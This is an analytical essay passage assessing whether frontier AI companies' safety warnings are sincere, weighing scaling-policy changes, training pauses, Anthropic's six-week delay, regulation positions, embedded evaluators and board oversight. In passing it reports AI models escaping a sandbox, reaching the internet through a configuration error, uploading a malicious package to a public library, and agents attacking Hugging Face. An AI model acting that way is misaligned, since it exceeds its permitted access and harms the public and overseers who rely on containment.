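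Of the differences between the Manhattan Project and AI development, the one that most helps today's dissenters is that they face less secrecy. Rotblat could not explain his reasons to his friends, and he published his account only after forty years. The Chicago scientists wrote that they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". Coxon gave his reasons publicly as soon as he resigned.

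## Have the companies paid a price for safety?

Since 2023, AI companies have made promises about what would make them stop, something nobody at Los Alamos wrote down in advance. Outsiders can therefore compare those promises with what the companies did when keeping them meant giving something up.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels by the harm they could do, much as laboratories grade dangerous germs, and set protections for each level, such as security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, the policy committed Anthropic to pause training until they were. This commitment didn't depend on rivals doing the same.

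OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, both companies joined Anthropic, Musk's xAI and twelve others in making safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

These promises were easy to keep at first because no model was near the dangerous levels. They became harder to keep as the models improved, and all four companies have since loosened a policy or delivered one late.

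| Company | What it promised | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause training if its protections fell behind its models (September 2023) | Narrowed a security standard in May 2025, about a week before first having to meet it; dropped the unilateral pause in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | To release no model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards (December 2023) | Since April 2025, has allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
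| Google DeepMind | To prepare protections for models that reach "critical capability levels" (May 2024) | Since February 2025, has said that adopting the protections may depend on whether other companies do |
| xAI | To turn a draft risk policy into a final one within three months (February 2025) | Published it in August 2025, about three months late |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind defend their exceptions by arguing that safeguards at one company do little good if another releases an equally dangerous system without them. Anthropic had added a similar exception in October 2024. xAI's policy was the least demanding. One of its conditions for releasing a model was a lie rate below 50% on a test of honesty under pressure.

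On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with one that separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest protections are now in the second group. Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to convince others of the danger. American politics had turned against regulation. And no company could provide the highest protections, such as security against a powerful state's spies, by itself. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anybody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead.

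Those competitors were racing in 2023 too, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic had hoped that others would copy its policy and that governments would then make something like it compulsory. Others did copy it within months, but governments didn't make it compulsory, so Anthropic had a fair reason to think the promise had not worked. But a leader who is rationalizing will also conclude that a rule was badly written just as it starts to matter, and Anthropic's models were by then approaching the higher levels. The change therefore doesn't show whether a leader was reasoning honestly or rationalizing. It is some evidence against pretence, because Anthropic published its reasons instead of letting the promise lapse quietly.

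According to *TIME*, Anthropic kept a weaker promise to delay development if its own leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

The change later damaged Anthropic's reputation. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). People with such different aims can't all have signed for the same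 reason, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many want a slowdown.

The accusation is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. The table shows no rival with a stricter promise in force. Anthropic attracts more of this criticism partly because it promised more.

### The Pentagon's terms

In the week it dropped the pause, Anthropic lost a large customer over a different principle. The Pentagon already had a contract for Claude worth up to $200 million, and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might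 exploit. Anthropic sued in March. Its chief financial officer told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Other companies took the business. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours, and Altman said it contained similar limits. xAI had reportedly already accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms, and Google later signed the deal that led Alex Turner to resign.

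This sacrifice was the easiest to check of those described here, because the government announced the penalty itself and Anthropic had to defend its figures in court. Anthropic also gained something from refusing, as Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days, though the company could hardly have planned on that.

The dispute shows that Anthropic is willing to lose money over a principle. It is weak evidence about whether Amodei fears extinction, since someone who thought AI could never escape control might still object to mass surveillance. His objection on weapons is partly related to that fear, because he argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough to choose targets.

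### Models held back

Anthropic and Google both gave up a lead by not releasing a chatbot in 2022. Google had other reasons for caution, including the damage a chatbot's mistakes could do to its reputation and search business, so its delay is weaker evidence that it feared a catastrophe. xAI doesn't appear to have held back any model on safety grounds.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but later made restricted access part of how it sells models. In November it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still gives up some customers, but far fewer than if it sold nothing.

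Restricting customers does not prevent accidents inside the company. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that an earlier version, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

### The September pledges

OpenAI had slowed down before anyone pledged to. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers test it. In the second week of September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work again, perhaps together with its rivals.

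OpenAI had another possible reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that OpenAI was short of computing power because so many people were using its new model, GPT-6 Astra. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the chips to serve paying customers. The shortage makes Altman's willingness to slow down weaker evidence of fear, though it doesn't show that he was pretending.

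Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and the heads of the other three companies agreed with him that weekend. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The only step Anthropic took alone was to let in embedded evaluators, which Altman promised to match. Everything else depended on other companies or on governments. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the leaders who agreed to it weren't offering to give any up.

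Altman came closer to a commitment in an interview the day before. He told *Fortune* that a 10% risk of catastrophe was not acceptable, and that he didn't think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on understanding and controlling its models (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). That was a condition for stopping, but he didn't say how much progress would be enough or who would judge it. OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

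Berkowitz reported on 13 September that David Sacks had dared the companies to slow down without the government's help and said in advance what it would prove if they failed. Sacks is a long-standing critic of Anthropic and not a neutral judge, but his test is much more useful because he set it before the result was known. Altman accepted its main premise, since he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, according to Huamani and Chan.

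The pledges did have an unintended downside for the two companies, because they worried some start-ups that buy their AI, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. That doesn't fit well with the theory that such warnings are advertising, although the worry may not have led to lost sales.

An antitrust suit filed on 21 September targets Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. The plaintiffs claim that the four made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for subscriptions (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The companies' easiest defence is that they never agreed on anything and only made similar statements in public, which is also what critics who call the pledges empty believe. A real slowdown would strengthen the case against them. The suit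 therefore makes a joint slowdown legally riskier, and gives a company that never intended to slow down a respectable excuse not to.

OpenAI's decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026, which Altman tied to safety, was a larger and more visible cost. Curry (2026) observed in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that it might give Anthropic more room for its own share sale, and Anthropic went on to raise a record sum while OpenAI raised nothing from the public. The reason for the decision is harder to confirm than the decision itself, since a company may also wait for a better price or to avoid competing with a larger sale. Waiting also doesn't make any model safer, except by sparing the company from shareholders' complaints while it slows down. The decision fits best with Altman being sincere, but it covered less than four months and left OpenAI free to list in 2027.

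### A pause after an escape

Later in September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed on 23 October, after tightening its security and barring internet access during frontier training. It restarted reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and let its staff use its most advanced models again, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause lasted at least three weeks and less than eight.

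OpenAI's three-week pause was a serious loss for a company whose rivals are at most a few months away. But the pause followed an accident, and even a leader with no fear of human extinction would want to fix a system that had just escaped, if only to avoid lawsuits and an angry Congress. Such a leader might have fixed the error and resumed within days, though, so the longer pause is modest evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously. OpenAI is the only source for what it stopped and when.

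### Has progress slowed?

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new top model in November, two months after agreeing that the pace should fall. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI ability, beating the record of 169 held by GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or two to three points every two months, so the five-point gain was about twice what that rate would produce in two months.

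Other measures support this result, which on its own could be luck. In November, OpenAI published figures showing how well its models predict text they haven't seen before, the basic skill that pretraining teaches. METR calculated from these figures that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). METR had also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

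None of these figures could have shown a slowdown that began in September, because companies had done most of the work on the November models before then. A training run that starts two months late will affect the index some time in 2027. Still, the figures show that the companies would have to slow down a great deal just to return to the pace of 2025. Amodei warned in September that progress would "still seem fast" even if companies slowed down. He is probably right, which means the public can't tell from new releases whether anyone has kept the pledge.

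### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

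Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had moved dozens in the preceding months. The new group comes mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes these as the teams dedicated to pushing the frontier. The group is only about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but skilled model builders are scarce, so the company is probably giving up more than the cost of their salaries.

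The cost of a six-week delay can be estimated roughly from Anthropic's revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the quarter before. If all this growth came from new models, having its products six weeks behind would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 16%, or roughly $2.6 billion in a quarter like the third. The true cost is probably smaller, because this assumption exaggerates the importance of new models and because Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve customers or improve its existing models.

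Investors didn't treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to Ortutay. The rise added about $3.5 billion to each founder's stake and about $260 billion to the company's value, a hundred times the estimated loss of revenue. The delay may not explain all of the rise, since Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of an AI breakthrough in defeating encryption, and Anthropic published its cryptography research the same day.

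Judging by these numbers, Anthropic seems to have gained at least as much from the delay as it gave up. But what a decision shows about a leader's beliefs depends on what he expected when he made it, and few people would expect a technology company's shares to jump because its next product is late. Amodei reduced his own risk by announcing the delay eleven days after the share sale. If he had announced it before the sale and frightened investors, Anthropic might have raised billions less. The leaders of the next company to announce a delay will know that Anthropic's shares rose, so their decision will be weaker evidence of what they believe.

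It is also hard to check whether the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Nobody outside the company can see a training run that hasn't begun. Amodei announced the delay on the last day of the month in which the run was supposed to start, and had not published a schedule that would show it was late. Another commenter replied that someone inside would expose the claim if it were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, since Anthropic's staff have spoken up this autumn, and the embedded evaluators could also check.

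Some of the work Anthropic is doing with the extra time is in its own commercial interest. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). A thief who copied Claude's weights could sell a rival product or remove its safeguards, so a company that cared only about profit would want good security too. The alignment work is better evidence of a sacrifice for safety, particularly Anthropic's new practice of checking how a major change in its algorithms affects alignment, and how easily people can monitor the resulting model, before using the change in training. These checks could lead Anthropic to give up methods that would make its models stronger.

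Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, with a regulator able to extend the wait. InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026) reports his argument that two weeks is enough to stop the tightest loop, in which each model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. If waiting were the only limit, a 14-day rule would allow 26 generations of models a year, and a 60- to 90-day rule would allow four to six. Training takes longer than two weeks, so the 14-day rule will rarely hold Anthropic back much.

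An honest leader racing less careful rivals could well choose a delay of this size. He would accept a loss that improves safety somewhat, but not one so large that a rival takes his place. A leader who rationalizes could choose it too, because it lets him feel responsible without changing his plans much. The delay is some evidence against pure pretence, but it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had announced it before the run was due and let an outsider confirm it. Mowshowitz similarly says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term loss, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances.

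A better test comes in January, when Anthropic will have to decide whether its work is good enough to begin, with its rivals six weeks closer and its new shareholders watching. If it extends the delay, it will have made a sacrifice it could easily have avoided. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it applied, which it has not spelled out.

### What the others had done by December

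OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits only as safeguards improve. They also wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the safeguards in place before each increase. Such a limit would be a large sacrifice for OpenAI if it took effect, but proposing it requires none, and the essay contains no new delay at OpenAI.

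OpenAI had done more than its essay suggests. Besides its two pauses, it published a new safety framework on 18 November that covers models from training to release. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of training models and using them internally since the summer, before Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have admitted that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors.

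Neither Google DeepMind nor Musk's company appears to have announced a delay of its own by early December. Google can say that it had no escape like OpenAI's to respond to, and Hassabis has consistently asked for a slowdown that everyone joins, so he has broken no promise by carrying on. But since September he has made no sacrifice that would help outsiders judge how strongly he believes in the danger. Musk wrote "Dario is right" in September, but his company has neither delayed a model nor published a stricter policy to show he meant to act on it. This fits his stated view that he probably wouldn't stop AI if he could.

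## Have the leaders accepted checks on themselves?

Leaders who delay a model can change their minds at any time. A law, an inspector or a board that can dismiss them would hold them to that decision. Leaders who honestly fear what competition may push them into have a reason to want such checks, while those who mainly want to avoid stricter rules will prefer checks they can cancel.

### State laws and political money

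California's SB 1047 would have required more of the companies than the state laws that followed it. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The later laws are mostly about disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require such reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The penalties are small. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's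 law is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

In the table, a dash means that a company has no well-known position of its own.

| Company | SB 1047 | Later state laws | Federal rules | Political committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed SB 53; criticised an early RAISE Act, then backed it; backed SB 315 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025; proposed compulsory testing in 2026 | $20 million to Public First Action |
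| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead; welcomed the final RAISE Act | Asked in 2025 for federal rules that override state ones | Its president, Greg Brockman, is a leading donor to Leading the Future |
| Google | Opposed it | Belongs to trade groups that opposed SB 53 | Asked in 2025 for federal rules that override state ones | — |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called SB 53 a positive step after it passed | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban | Set up its own |
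| xAI | Musk supported it | — | — | — |

Of the five columns, SB 1047 is the best test of whether leaders accept checks on themselves, because it could have forced a company to do something it didn't want to do. Musk supported it, although he has done little since to suggest that he would welcome such a law now. Anthropic gave it qualified support. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence, since it already published a safety framework and the law made its rivals do the same. A company that only wanted to avoid stricter rules could have accepted all three of the later laws.

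Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained in 2025 that the RAISE Act was too broad and might burden smaller companies. A company using regulation to shut out newcomers would have little reason to raise that objection, though large companies also cite the interests of small ones when they want a bill weakened. *WIRED* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, separate from SB 315, that would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill.

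The companies are divided in much the same way in their political spending. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million from Brockman, Andreessen's investment firm and others. It wants a single, light federal framework to replace state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put $20 million into a committee focused only on California. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

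Brockman gives his own money, and OpenAI has said that it doesn't fund such committees. But he and Altman also wrote November's essay on limiting superintelligence. If he has changed his mind since 2025, he could easily show it by asking the committee to support a binding limit.

### What Anthropic asked Congress for

In June, Amodei proposed treating powerful AI models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release.

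On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

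The draft was also weaker than what Amodei's essay had proposed. He had wanted the government to inspect the testers and to be able to act against "unacceptable" risks, and proving that a catastrophe is imminent is much harder than showing that a risk is unacceptable. Anthropic says its own tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A government lawyer with less access to the model would have little hope of proving to a judge that a catastrophe is imminent.

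Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. Amodei had asked in his essay for protection against political favouritism, and the Trump administration had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms. A government that can block any model it calls dangerous can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. That risk would justify letting a court review a decision to block a model, but not such a high standard of proof, and it has nothing to do with licensing evaluators.

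The leak is moderate evidence against Anthropic. A company that wants credit for supporting regulation without much regulation would likely praise strong rules in public and soften them in the bill's text. But a sincere company might also circulate a weak bill because it thinks nothing stronger can pass. Whether Anthropic supports the stronger bill if it gains votes would show which explanation is right.

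Experts and former government evaluators made a similar complaint in September. They told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

### The White House Accord

In August, the largest companies and the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). That secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the companies accepted.

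The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its name is misleading, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Amodei, Musk, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

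- controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord doesn't force companies to do any of this. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Earlier the same day,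 Trump had said his government would not support guardrails.

The two-page document says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the Accord as a stopgap, with Trump opposed to federal legislation and Congress at an impasse. A company that wanted to delay binding rules would have had good reason to sign.

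Huang and Zuckerberg, who have both made light of the danger, signed the same document as Musk and Amodei, so a signature is almost no evidence that the signer fears a catastrophe. Amodei told reporters that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei went further than the Accord in September, when he pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Constantin reports that Anthropic's version included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI.

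Anthropic's independent evaluations began in October with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that the company was talking to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they assess. On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

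| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | People OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| What they can see | Internal tools, from company offices and equipment | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
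| What they can publish | Their conclusions, with redactions that Anthropic can require | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Delivered by early December | A report on 5 November | Nothing due yet | Work just starting |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices. They produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Removing such information protects Anthropic's lead as much as it protects the public.

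METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. So readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from the cases it flagged, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later report was about how fast Anthropic improves its models, where a company has more trade secrets to protect.

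The November assessment was uncomfortable for Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that it raised concern about how close companies are to AI that improves itself, and that some people responded by calling for regulation. One of them was Bores. A company that only wanted to look safe might not have let METR publish the assessment two weeks before a share sale. But investors reading it would have learned that Anthropic's main business plan, using AI to improve AI, was working.

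OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

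Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can refuse to confirm it, though Apollo may then say so publicly. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits on its work as essential to the deal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

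The restriction on Transluce matters most for the danger Christiano fears from models used only inside a company. Transluce can examine at least one such model, but it can't publish any results about it. It gives its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, where Christiano sits, and can also take disputes about access to that committee. The public will therefore have to rely on a committee that answers to no one outside the Foundation.

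Goodfire will study what goes on inside OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so its role is hardly inspection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work, but he welcomes it and credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as keeping its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge. The Accord calls for an outside evaluator but does not mention employee-like access, so a company can cite it to excuse itself from a stronger promise like Altman's.

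Neither programme is backed by law, unlike the bank supervisors in Karpf's comparison. Amodei could end METR's access at Anthropic, and OpenAI decides whether an assessor gets more access than it already has. Karpf, citing the former regulator Lina Khan, adds that the Federal Trade Commission could already enforce the law against AI companies far more aggressively. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

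OpenAI's pilots are inspections that a company avoiding stricter rules would accept, because OpenAI chooses the subject and controls most of the evidence. Anthropic gives up more control under its arrangement. That arrangement would be a much stronger check if Anthropic signed a contract it could not cancel, with an evaluator paid by the government or a common fund. In the Indian study of pollution auditors, changing who chose and paid the auditors was a large part of what made their reports honest.

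### OpenAI's three dismissals

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Both accounts come from the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

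Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and a well-meant leak can still do harm. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the information went to an evaluator that OpenAI had chosen to work with. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who saw three colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell METR. Five weeks later, OpenAI's new programme set rules for these conversations. Some former OpenAI safety researchers find its conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

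SB 53 may not have helped the three. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain managers and colleagues, but not those who report it to a private evaluator like METR. A researcher who thinks the public is in danger therefore has more protection if she calls the attorney general than if she explains the technical problem to outside evaluators, who are better able to understand it.

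The dismissals also followed reports that OpenAI had ignored its staff before. Duball relays a *New York Times* account, based on company emails, that employees raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. This is stronger evidence than the dismissals because it concerns how the company responded to a warning that turned out to be right.

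Anthropic's treatment of dissenters looks better. It does not appear to have punished Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, for his blunt public post in September. But firing him weeks before a share sale would have been very damaging, so even a company that resented him would have kept him.

### Who can overrule a chief executive?

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, shortly before a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out, including Helen Toner, left the board.

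A law firm that reviewed Altman's removal concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. People often remember the episode instead as safety-minded directors trying to stop a reckless executive. The review's conclusion deserves some caution because OpenAI commissioned it. Whatever the directors' motives, the episode shows that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive is of little use if the staff and investors would rather keep him.

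No public record shows that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to stop a release against Altman's wishes. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, but do not say who made the decision.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, who could in principle dismiss Amodei. But the founders need only the employees' support to overrule the trust, and Altman's return to OpenAI makes it easy to imagine that they would get it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and expects it to run the company only once enough founders have left.

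The other companies have fewer checks on their leaders. Hassabis answers to Google, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, and Musk controls those of SpaceX, which owns xAI. xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation in 2024, according to CNBC. The Accord calls for an independent board committee at each company, but where one man can replace the directors, the committee's independence depends on him.

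Nobody appears to have overruled the head of a frontier company on safety grounds. Perhaps the heads have been careful enough that no one needed to, but that is hard to believe of every company, since OpenAI neglected security warnings.

### The warnings in court

Outsiders are now trying to impose a check that no company has accepted. On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and citing the leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

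That puts the companies' lawyers in an awkward position. If they argue that the danger is remote, they contradict Amodei's 25% estimate and the concerns Anthropic described to its investors. If they accept that the danger is serious, they help the plaintiffs. Their best answer is probably that a California court can't stop Chinese developers, so halting the American ones might make everyone less safe. Altman and Musk could give the same answer. Zuckerberg would find it easier to deny the danger, since he has never said much about it.

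The companies will almost certainly fight the suit, but that won't show that their leaders' warnings were insincere, because even a leader who wanted a worldwide halt might oppose one that bound only his own country. The suit does make warnings riskier, though, since an executive who says nothing gives the plaintiffs less to quote.
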